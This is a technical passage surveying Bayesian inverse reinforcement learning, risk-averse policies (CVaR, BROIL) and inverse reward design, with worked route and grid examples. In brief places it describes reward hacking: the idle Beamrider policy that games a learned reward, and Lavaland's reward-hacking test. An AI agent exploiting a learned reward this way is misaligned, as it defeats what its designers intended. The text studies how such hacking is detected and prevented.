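A small counterexample has two equally likely rewards, R1 and R2, and two decision states. The agent chooses once between actions a and b, and cannot move from one decision state to the other.

| Choice | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
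| State 1, action b | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| State 2, action a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2, action b | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The mean-reward policy chooses a in both states. Under either reward it has a regret of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its expected summed loss and expected maximum loss are both 1. A policy that chooses a in state 1 and b in state 2 has no regret under R1 and regrets of 1 and 1.2 under R2. Its expected summed loss is 1.1, which is worse, but its expected maximum loss is only 0.6. The maximum counts only the worst state under each reward function, so it favours policies whose bad states all occur under the same reward. In this example, the mean-reward policy has the higher expected loss for every p-norm with p above about 1.16, including the ordinary Euclidean norm (p = 2), where the expected losses are 1 and 0.78.

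The mistake has limited practical importance. An agent that starts in one known state has only one regret. If the starting state is random, the natural measure is a weighted average of the regrets, and the theorem holds for that too. Ramachandran and Amir measured policy loss with the sum in their experiments, as did Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis. The latter note that this sum is proportional to the expected loss from a uniformly random start. Schwarzer and colleagues restate the theorem for expected return alone.

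### The mean or the most probable reward?

So far the comparison has been with an agent certain of the average reward. In practice, the alternative is often an agent certain of the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that five earlier methods amount to computing a MAP estimate, each with its own prior and measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour.

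Keeping the whole posterior does change the policy compared with using only the MAP estimate. If the harmful return were −50 instead of −20, the short route would average 4 and the mean-reward policy would be to take the long one. A robot using the MAP estimate would assume that the ground was harmless and still take the short route, however bad the harm was, as long as harm was the less likely possibility.

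The MAP estimate also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose we split the harmless case into ten slightly different rewards, each with a probability of 0.09 and a short-route return close to 10. The short route's average return barely changes, but the harmful reward, at 0.1, is now the most probable single candidate. A robot using the MAP estimate therefore takes the long route, although it has learned nothing new about the ground.

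Choi and Kim nevertheless argue for the MAP estimate, because the posterior mean includes infinitely many rewards that don't fit the demonstrations, so the agent may contradict the expert. They illustrate this with a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is best in every state. The demonstrations show the expert choosing it in all five states. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still chooses the second action at the left end, while the policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's.

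The optimal policy for an average of rewards can include actions the expert never took. The rewards that make a given policy optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so if every reward in the posterior made the expert's full policy optimal, their mean would too. But Boltzmann rationality leaves every reward some probability, because the expert might have made a mistake, and rewards that don't fit the expert's policy can pull the mean away. An agent that departs from the demonstrations for this reason is acting as if the expert was wrong, which is a good choice on average if the posterior is correct.

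The chain example also depends heavily on the prior. Choi and Kim use normal distributions centred on the true rewards and say the prior mean equals the true reward, but they also restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which moves the prior means to about 0.47 at the left end and 0.54 at the right. If the ends of the chain hold the agent in place, going right from every state is optimal only when the right-hand reward is at least 3.9 times the left-hand one. The prior mean therefore gave the wrong policy before any demonstrations, although the prior peaked at the true rewards. The prior can't be the whole explanation, because the MAP estimate also gave the right policy with a uniform prior, which has no peak.

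Choi and Kim's larger experiments, which are harder to dismiss, compared the two estimates on grids of 576 and 1,024 squares, using the same prior and likelihood for both. With the true prior, the MAP policy lost less return in all four comparisons. Three of the gaps were small, but in the fourth the MAP policy lost 0.16 and the other policy lost 2.21. Choi and Kim describe the MAP estimate as consistently better, which isn't quite accurate for the uniform prior. With that prior, the MAP policy lost less return in three comparisons but more in the fourth (1.63 against 0.35), and the MAP reward estimates were further from the truth in all four.

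These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the mean-reward policy the highest expected return only if the posterior is exact and the model is right. The simulated experts followed their optimal policies instead of making Boltzmann errors, and Choi and Kim averaged over only ten sets of demonstrations. They also found that the random walk took far longer to converge than their method, so its estimate of the mean may have been poor. Still, anyone who estimates the mean faces the same difficulties, and the MAP estimate may be easier to get right.

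A car-racing simulation shows how much a small difference in the estimated reward can matter. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and each step at high speed on the track at 0.1. Both methods overestimated the value of speed by about a factor of three, with 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps and the MAP policy in 25. The mean-reward policy took 33 steps and spent far more time driving fast around the track.

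### The scale problem

Averaging rewards requires a common unit, which is hard to justify because a perfect demonstrator would behave the same if its reward function were doubled. Suppose we double only the harmful reward function in the route example. If the ground is harmful, the short route now returns −40 and the long route returns 12, so the long route is still the better choice under that hypothesis. But the averages become 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 for the short route and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.6 for the long one, so the robot switches to the long route, as it would if we had multiplied by only 1.4.

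The relative scale of two candidate rewards therefore acts as an extra weight on top of their probabilities. The rescaling in Ramachandran and Amir's convergence argument is safe because it happens after the averaging, when the candidates' relative weights are already fixed. Rescaling each candidate separately before averaging can change those weights.

Putting all the candidate rewards on the same scale to avoid this problem would remove the mean's main advantage over the MAP estimate, which is that it takes the size of the harm into account. If the gap between the best and worst route is set to 1 under each candidate, for instance, the short route is better by 1 with probability 0.9 and worse by 1 with probability 0.1, so it wins by 0.8 on average. It would win by the same 0.8 if the harm were a thousand times worse, because the average now depends only on how probable it is that each route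 is better.

Fixing β is a more principled solution, because doubling a candidate reward then predicts a more reliable demonstrator instead of just changing the units. With β at 1, doubling the difference between two Q-values from 1 to 2 raises the chance that the demonstrator picks the better action from 73% to 88%. The demonstrator's mistakes are therefore evidence about the reward's scale. If someone takes the better action in seven choices out of ten, those choices are about three times as likely under the smaller difference as under the larger one.

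Demonstrations reveal the reward's scale only if the demonstrator makes some mistakes. If two actions' Q-values differ by 5, a demonstrator with a β of 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and doubling the reward raises this to 99.995%. Ten correct choices in a row are only 7% more likely under the doubled reward, so the estimate of its scale still comes almost entirely from the prior. In a related result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) varied how close to optimal a robot expected its teacher to be, and found that the robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected near-perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same best path.

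A fixed β also needs a good justification. If it is set to half its correct value, the rewards inferred from the demonstrations will be twice as large as they should be. This is harmless if it affects every candidate reward equally, but it can change the policy when the prior or the designer has set the size of some rewards independently. Inferring β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, leaves the scale undetermined again. In their experiments, the prior sets the scale by keeping the expected reward for each action between 0 and 1.

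Even a correct β would settle only part of the question for the delivery robot. Doubling the whole harmful reward function also doubles the differences between actions on familiar ground, so the demonstrator's mistakes there could be evidence against the doubled function. But doubling only the harm, from −20 to −40, would not change the demonstrator's behavior, so the demonstrations can't be evidence against it. The averages would then be 5 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the robot would again take the long route.

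## What does a risk-averse policy gain, and what does it cost?

The delivery robot that maximises mean reward takes the short route for an average gain of 1, and accepts a one in ten chance of a return of −20. Many owners would not take that risk. A risk-averse robot gives extra weight to the reward functions under which its policy does badly, so its choices depend on the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. It usually gives up some average return as a result. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what counts as a bad outcome, and on how accurate the posterior is about unlikely reward functions.

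### From the worst case to the worst 10%

The most cautious option is to ignore the probabilities and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in some set. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat this as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's lane and whether it has hit anything. The learner picks a policy, and the opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert's. Over many rounds, the opponent gradually moves weight to the features on which the learner is furthest behind. Given enough examples, the final policy is nearly as good as the expert's and may be substantially better.

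*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the argument behind such guarantees. If a policy matches the expert under the reward in the set that is least favourable to it, it also matches the expert under every other reward in the set, including the true reward if the set contains it.

The weakness of planning for the worst case is that one far-fetched candidate reward function can determine the robot's choice. The robot takes the long route even if the probability that the short one causes harm is one in a million.

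The value at risk (VaR) is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with a stated probability, such as 90%. For the short route this is 10, because the ground is harmless with probability 0.9. VaR does not depend on how bad the returns below the cut-off are, so it would still be 10 if the harmful return were −20,000. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the returns over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. The worst 10% consists entirely of the harmful case, so the short route has a CVaR of −20. For the worst 20%, half of which is harmless, it is −5.

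| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Takes the long route if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 13.3% |
| VaR, 90% | 10 | 6 | 10% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Worst case | −20 | 6 | 0 |

CVaR and the worst case give the same values here, but only CVaR would change if harm became less likely. With a 1% chance of harm, the worst 10% would be nine-tenths harmless and would average 7, so the robot would take the short route. Looking only at the worst 10% makes the robot ten times as sensitive to the probability of harm as using the mean does.

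### BROIL: a weight on the mean and a weight on the tail

Looking only at the tail can lead to absurd behaviour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driverless car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They also point out that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car that sees a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a new floor pattern has much less to fear. Their method, BROIL, therefore maximises

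λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of return

where the user sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, this gives the mean-reward policy, and with λ at 0 it considers only the tail. In the route example, using the worst 10%, the short route scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) = 27λ − 20 and the long route always scores 6. The robot takes the short route only if λ exceeds 26/27, or about 0.963. Even a robot that puts 95% of the weight on the average takes the long one, because the short route is better by only 1 on average and worse by 26 in the tail.

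BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. The trick is to search over state-action frequencies instead of policies. Let u(s, a) be the discounted visits to state s, as in the mean-reward theorem, but counted separately for each action a. The return under the i-th sampled reward is then Gᵢ = Σ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), which is linear in u. Not every table of frequencies is possible, because the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s,

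Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The sum on the left runs over the actions in s, and the one on the right runs over all previous states and actions. These constraints are also linear.

CVaR doesn't look linear, because the rewards that make up the tail change with the policy. A standard formula avoids sorting the returns:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − Gᵢ)]

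Here q is the worst share, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th reward, and σ is a threshold that the program optimizes along with the policy. For the short route and the worst 20%, the best threshold is 10. The return falls short of it by 30 with probability 0.1, so the CVaR is 10 − (0.1 × 30)/0.2 = −5, as before. The program replaces each shortfall with a variable zᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least σ − Gᵢ, which makes the program linear. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

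This took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares, once the posterior was available. Brown, Niekum and Petrik note that optimising VaR directly is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

The policy with the best CVaR is often random. Suppose a robot can take either of two short routes over different kinds of unfamiliar ground. At most one is harmful, and each has a 10% chance of being the harmful one. Either route alone has a CVaR of −20 for the worst 10%. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, its expected return is −5 when either route is harmful, so its CVaR rises to −5. But the probability of a −20 return on any one trip is still 10%. BROIL averages over the coin tosses before computing CVaR, so this hedge helps the owner of a large fleet but not someone who will make only one trip.

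### BROIL's two case studies

The first case study does involve something like a fleet, a factory with many machines. Each machine goes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown, Niekum and Petrik had no demonstrations for this problem, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and considered the worst 1%. The mean-reward policy never replaces anything. With λ at 0, the factory always replaces parts at the last stage and sometimes does so at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave much better CVaR for a small loss of average return. This result is encouraging, but such a favourable trade-off depends on the heavy-tailed prior they chose.

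In the second case study, a single demonstrator walks to an exit in the bottom right corner of a grid and prefers white cells to red ones. The demonstration doesn't show how bad red is, or what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and looked at the worst 5%. They compared BROIL with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a single reward, and with LPAL, a worst-case method similar to Syed and Schapire's. The other two methods produced highly random policies. The LPAL policy avoided red but often wandered before leaving, and the maximum entropy policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes walked away from the exit.

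BROIL did better than both in average return and in the tail, but the comparison favoured it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik scored every policy on the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised, without choosing a true reward. They also changed LPAL. The original assumes that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, but their version lets the opponent choose the sign of each weight. If the learner collects more of some feature than the demonstrator did, the opponent can give that feature a negative weight. Under this rule, the learner can never beat the demonstrator, and its best option is to match how often the demonstrator encountered each feature. The result is evidence against giving the opponent unlimited freedom, but we can learn little from it about a worst-case method with a well-chosen set of rewards.

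### Bad compared with what?

BROIL has two versions, which produce different paths in the grid because they use different reference points. The path from the version that uses the CVaR of return crosses a red cell even with λ at 0, while the path from the version that first subtracts the demonstrator's return avoids red cells completely.

In the route example, suppose we add 100 to the return of every route under the harmful hypothesis. This doesn't change which route is better under either hypothesis, or by how much.

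| | Harmless (0.9) | Harmful (0.1) | Mean | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, return | 10 | 80 | 17 | 10 |
| Long route, return | 6 | 106 | 16 | 6 |
| Short route, regret | 0 | 26 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Long route, regret | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 4 |

The short route's mean return is still higher by 1, and its CVaR of return is now higher too, whereas before the addition the long route's was. The harmful hypothesis now gives the highest returns, so it is no longer in the worst 10%, even though it is still the only hypothesis under which the choice of route matters much. The addition doesn't change regret, so a robot that minimises the CVaR of regret still takes the long route.

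We can't learn from demonstrations which constant to use, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between Q-values. In a problem that never ends, with a γ of 0.95, adding 5 to the reward of every state raises the return of every policy by 100. The agent's caution may then depend on a detail of the prior that nobody thought about.

A scaled-down version of BROIL's grid shows why the method's two formulations give different results. Suppose a shortcut crosses three white cells and one red cell, a detour crosses six white cells, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells. Two reward functions are equally likely, and we ignore discounting.

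| | White −1, red −1.2 | White −0.1, red −3 | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, return | −4.2 | −3.3 | −4.2 |
| Detour, return | −6 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Shortcut, compared with demonstrator | 0.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Detour, compared with demonstrator | −1 | −0.1 | −1 |

When an agent measures risk by its own returns, it mainly guards against a large penalty on every step, so it takes the shorter route to the exit through the red cell. When it measures risk relative to the demonstrator's returns, the penalty for white cells mostly cancels, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The agent then mainly guards against a large penalty for red, so it takes the detour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik explain their result in the same way. The posterior includes rewards that penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more.

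The CVaR of return makes sense when zero means something outside the model, as it does for the factory's costs. Zero usually has no such meaning for rewards inferred from behaviour, so regret or a comparison with the demonstrator is safer. But neither solves the scale problem. If we multiply only the harmless reward function by 7, the long route's regret under it rises from 4 to 28. This is more than the short route's 26, so the robot switches to the short route. Brown, Niekum and Petrik set the scale by giving every vector of feature weights a length of 1, but this is a convention, and the robot's caution depends on it.

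### Risk aversion in larger problems

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. PG-BROIL, introduced by Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, needs neither. It repeatedly tries out a policy and makes the actions that worked well more likely. It scores each set of trial runs under every sampled reward and gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards that fall in the worst share. With λ at 0.5 and the worst share set to 10%, a reward in that share counts 11 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. This requires more computation than ordinary training but no extra trial runs.

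One of their tests is much like the delivery robot's problem. A simulated robot heads for a goal and can cut across grey ground, which is worth 5 on average but has a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot drove straight across with a high λ, partly avoided the grey ground with λ at 0.45, and took a longer path around nearly all of it with a low λ. Setting λ to 0 should give the highest CVaR by definition, but the resulting policy had a lower CVaR than the one for λ at 0.2 and no higher average return. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when only the tail counts.

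The more interesting tests start from human preferences and use Bayesian REX to obtain the posterior. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method. It first trains a network to compress each observation into a short list of features, then infers how much each feature contributes to the reward from people's judgements of which demonstration in a pair is better. Computing the likelihood only requires adding up the features of each demonstration, with no planning, so the method can draw 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop.

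In TrashBot, a robot has to collect litter in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. During the test, a region that the demonstrations never entered is sometimes in the way. The table compares PG-BROIL with policies that use the same kind of preferences but optimise a single reward, either the one that best fits the preferences or the posterior mean. The spreads are standard deviations.

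| | Best-fitting reward | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey area | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in unknown region | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Reacher: steps at target | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Javed and colleagues also tested the Atari game Boxing, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7.

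In TrashBot, the cautious robot collected five times as much litter as the mean-reward robot, so caution does not seem to have hurt performance here. The mean reward gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up litter, so a robot could get most of that reward by doing very little. Many sampled rewards gave the white area a negative value, so a robot whose objective accounted for the worst cases could not rely on being there for reward and had to collect litter.

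But a robot can collect litter without leaving the white area, so a perfect optimiser should have done so under the mean reward too. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage probably comes from giving the training process a clearer signal. Reacher is a better test of caution itself. Under the posterior, the unknown region could be anything from very good to very bad. It was slightly good on average, so the arm trained on the mean reward often entered it. The PG-BROIL arm mostly stayed out and spent about as much time at the target as the other arm did.

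The size of the gains is uncertain. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the λ that gave the best results (0.8 and 0.3), but a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ that way. The Reacher and Boxing results come from only three training runs.

### What happens with an accurate posterior?

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on the same 100 random grids they used to check the accuracy of QVIRL and AVRIL. For each method, they computed one policy that maximises mean return under the method's own posterior and one that maximises CVaR for the worst 10%. They then evaluated every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's reference posterior. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The figures after ± are standard errors.

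| Policy | True return | Mean return under reference posterior | Worst 10% under reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
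| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |

With the accurate sampler, risk aversion makes little difference. The CVaR policy's return is 2.2 higher in the worst 10%, but its mean posterior return is 4.4 lower. Its true return is 0.4 higher, which is far less than the standard errors. The gain in the worst 10% is also smaller than its standard errors, although a policy that maximises this quantity exactly can't do worse on it. Both policies ran on the same grids, so the standard errors of the differences could be smaller than the separate standard errors imply, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report them.

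The mean-reward policy may already avoid most of the danger in these grids. The prior gives an unseen square a reward of −1 on average, so even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to stay on familiar ground unless it has evidence that somewhere else is better. Risk aversion makes a difference when unfamiliar ground is attractive on average, as it was in the route example.

The two posterior columns use the same scale as the true returns, which is why some scores exceed 100. The score of 112.1 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent overestimates its policy, because Bajgar and colleagues divide the returns on each grid by the gap in return between its best policy and a random one. This inflates the scores on grids with poor true rewards, which is where a reasonable posterior will tend to overestimate the rewards.

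QVIRL's CVaR policy gives up 16.8 in mean posterior return and gains only 0.7 in the worst 10%. Its true return is also 3.9 lower, but that loss could be chance, since it is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Unlike a mean-reward policy, a CVaR policy depends on that tail, where approximations are usually worst.

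Risk aversion raises the true return of AVRIL's policy from −22.2, which is worse than random, to 36.7, even though that reasoning predicts an especially bad result because AVRIL's intervals are much too narrow. The mean posterior return rises too, which contradicts Bajgar and colleagues' remark that CVaR lowers it for every method. Possibly, a mean-reward agent goes to the square AVRIL overrates most and stays there, while a CVaR agent spreads its visits over several squares so that no single error can ruin its return. Risk aversion can therefore compensate for a bad posterior, although a bad posterior can also make it work less well. With either criterion, the accurate posterior still gives about twice the true return of AVRIL's CVaR policy, so improving the inference should probably come first.

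The last row of the table shows that an excellent policy can look terrible to the agent. The truly optimal policy has a worst-10% score of −4.1, far below the 59.9 of ValueWalk's mean-reward policy. It goes wherever the rewards are actually good, including many squares that the demonstrations didn't reach, where the posterior is uncertain. Given what it knows, a cautious agent would be right to reject this policy.

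### Using the posterior to judge a finished policy

A posterior can also be useful without changing how the agent plans. Someone who already has a policy, from any source, can use the posterior to estimate how bad it might be before deploying it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
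2. Compute the policy's regret under each one.
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report a value slightly above the chosen percentile, to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th regret in the list, and the bound with 95% confidence is the 961st. This margin assumes independent samples, but Brown and Niekum draw theirs with a version of PolicyWalk, whose samples aren't independent, so the real confidence is somewhat lower.

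Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids with perfect demonstrations. It was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. It overestimated the regret by 0.94 on average after one demonstration, and by 0.13 after nine. A theoretical guarantee from Syed and Schapire overestimated the regret by 143 after one demonstration, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the new bound does with one. The new bound needs far fewer demonstrations, but it depends on the model of the demonstrator. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random and β was set to 50, the bound was often too low. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 worked well.

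A driving simulation shows how misleading a worst-case criterion can be by comparison. The evidence was a single demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. Brown and Niekum then ranked three policies by two upper bounds on regret, one from the posterior and one from the worst possible reward:

| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound (95%) | Worst-case bound |
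|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranks the safest one last. The worst-case bound is computed as if the reward depended only on the feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration. The safe driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, so its bound is based on a reward that only penalizes being in the right lane. Even a driver who aims at other cars gets a better bound, because collisions take up less of the time than lane choice does. A posterior can rule out such rewards because they don't fit the demonstrator's choices.

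Brown, Coleman and colleagues used the same idea to look for reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on a learned reward without doing what people wanted. In the Atari game Beamrider, surviving for a long time strongly raised a policy's return under their posterior. After the player has been shot, the game sends no more enemies until the player moves, so a policy that does nothing can survive for tens of thousands of frames without scoring a point. This idle policy would have seemed good judged by its high mean return alone, but its return at the 5th percentile was deeply negative, which marked it as risky. When the researchers added it as a low-ranked demonstration and reran the inference, the new posterior no longer had this flaw.

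A poor tail score is a reason to inspect a policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad. The idle Beamrider player and the optimal policy in Bajgar and colleagues' grids both look risky because they spend much of their time in situations that the evidence didn't cover. The posterior can't distinguish them without more evidence about those situations. Using the bound as an automatic filter would therefore reject the optimal policy along with the idle player.

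## Can uncertainty protect against a reward that left something out?

The delivery robot has two candidate rewards only because we gave it a prior that contained both. Most robots start with a single reward function, which a designer writes and then adjusts until the robot's behaviour looks right in a few test environments. The finished function still assigns a value to ground that none of the tests included, even if the designer never thought about it. If that value makes the ground look harmless, the robot takes the short route.

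In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They call it the proxy reward, as distinct from the true reward the designer has in mind. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the proxy, much as it would to a demonstration.

### A reward function as evidence

The method assumes that designers are likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, regardless of what it would do elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise has to consider which other rewards the designer could have written.

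They describe rewards as weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares on a path. The likelihood is then

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · f(proxy)) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate list of true weights, and f(proxy) lists how often the robot would meet each feature in the training environment if it optimised the proxy. The weighted sum of these counts, w · f(proxy), is the true return of that behaviour. The rationality coefficient β now expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · f) over every proxy the designer could have written. The posterior is proportional to this likelihood times the prior P(w).

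Suppose the training environment offers a path over four dirt squares and a shorter one over two grass squares. The designer writes a proxy with −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, which the environment doesn't contain. The robot takes the dirt path. If β is 1 and half of all possible proxies lead to each path, four candidates for the true reward compare as follows:

| True reward (dirt is −1 in all) | Dirt path | Grass path | Chance of a proxy that leads to the dirt path |
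|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 |
| Grass −3, lava −20 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 |
| Grass −3, lava +20 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 |
| Grass −1, lava 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The proxy is good evidence that the designer dislikes grass, but not evidence about lava. No training path crosses lava, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). The posterior for that weight is therefore as wide as the prior, even though the designer gave it an exact value.

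*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that a designer should write a reward even if the robot won't take it literally, because the behaviour people can produce themselves is often not optimal under any reward. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling its motors directly. A robot that infers a reward from an order and then optimises that reward will not carry out an order that isn't the best choice under any reward. A proxy reward avoids this problem, because optimising it always leads to behaviour that is best under some reward.

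### The constant that doesn't cancel

PolicyWalk could ignore P(D) because it is the same for every candidate reward and cancels in the ratio. Z(w) differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel, and computing each of its terms requires solving a planning problem for another proxy. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Leaving Z(w) out would favour candidates that give every path in training a large bonus, which is the same flaw as in Ramachandran and Amir's original likelihood.

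Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans for each, and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible paths, raised to the power β, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would have done in training under the proxy, then infers a reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger β is.

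This is convenient, but it can count the same evidence several times. Suppose β is 10 and the true reward for grass is either −3 or −2. At −2, both paths are equally good, so a designer would still write a proxy that leads to the dirt path half the time. The exact formula therefore favours −3 by a factor of only 2, while ten pretended demonstrations favour it by a factor of 288. The approximation can thus make the robot overconfident about familiar ground, though it doesn't change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

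### From a wide posterior to a different route

Inverse reward design changes the delivery robot's beliefs a good deal, but not its choice of route. If the designer's proxy reward has no penalty for the unfamiliar ground, a robot that takes the proxy literally expects a return of 10 from the short route. A robot that uses inverse reward design goes back to the prior, which gives a 10% chance of harm, and expects 7. Both robots take the short route because the long one is worth 6.

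Bajgar and colleagues (2026) isolated the planner's effect on one small, illustrative grid, although they inferred rewards from demonstrations instead of a proxy. Their agent knew the reward of every square almost exactly, except for one whose prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent planned with the posterior mean, heading for the unknown square had a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for turning away. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations of the same posterior reduced the Q-value of heading for the square to 2.7, and the agent went around it.

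The original experiments use a cruder planner, which draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case return over that set. How cautious the robot is depends partly on the size of the set. With ten samples, the delivery robot has a 35% chance of drawing no harmful reward and therefore taking the short route. With 50 samples, that chance falls to 0.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of taking the worst case. The planner can use the single sample that is worst for the whole path, or the worst sample at each step. Suppose a path crosses two kinds of unfamiliar ground, and each sample gives one of them a penalty of 20 and the other none. The path's total penalty is 20 under every sample, but the step-by-step planner counts 40. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in their tests, even though it plans for a reward that no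 sample contains. They suggest that it copes better when the samples represent the posterior poorly, because different samples can penalize different kinds of ground. The whole-path version needs a single sample that penalizes all of them.

Like BROIL, this planner also needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three:

- *The starting state.* Its value is 0 under every sample, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
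- *The training behaviour.* The planner compares each path with the average feature counts that the proxy produced in training, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce them.
- *All possible paths.* The planner subtracts a measure of how much reward is available in the environment under each sample.

The training behaviour worked best. The researchers think this is because their test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually still find a path like the ones from training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

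### Lavaland

They tested the method on a grid world called Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava. The measure is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | How the proxy can fail |
|---|---|---|
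| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Nothing in training tested the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
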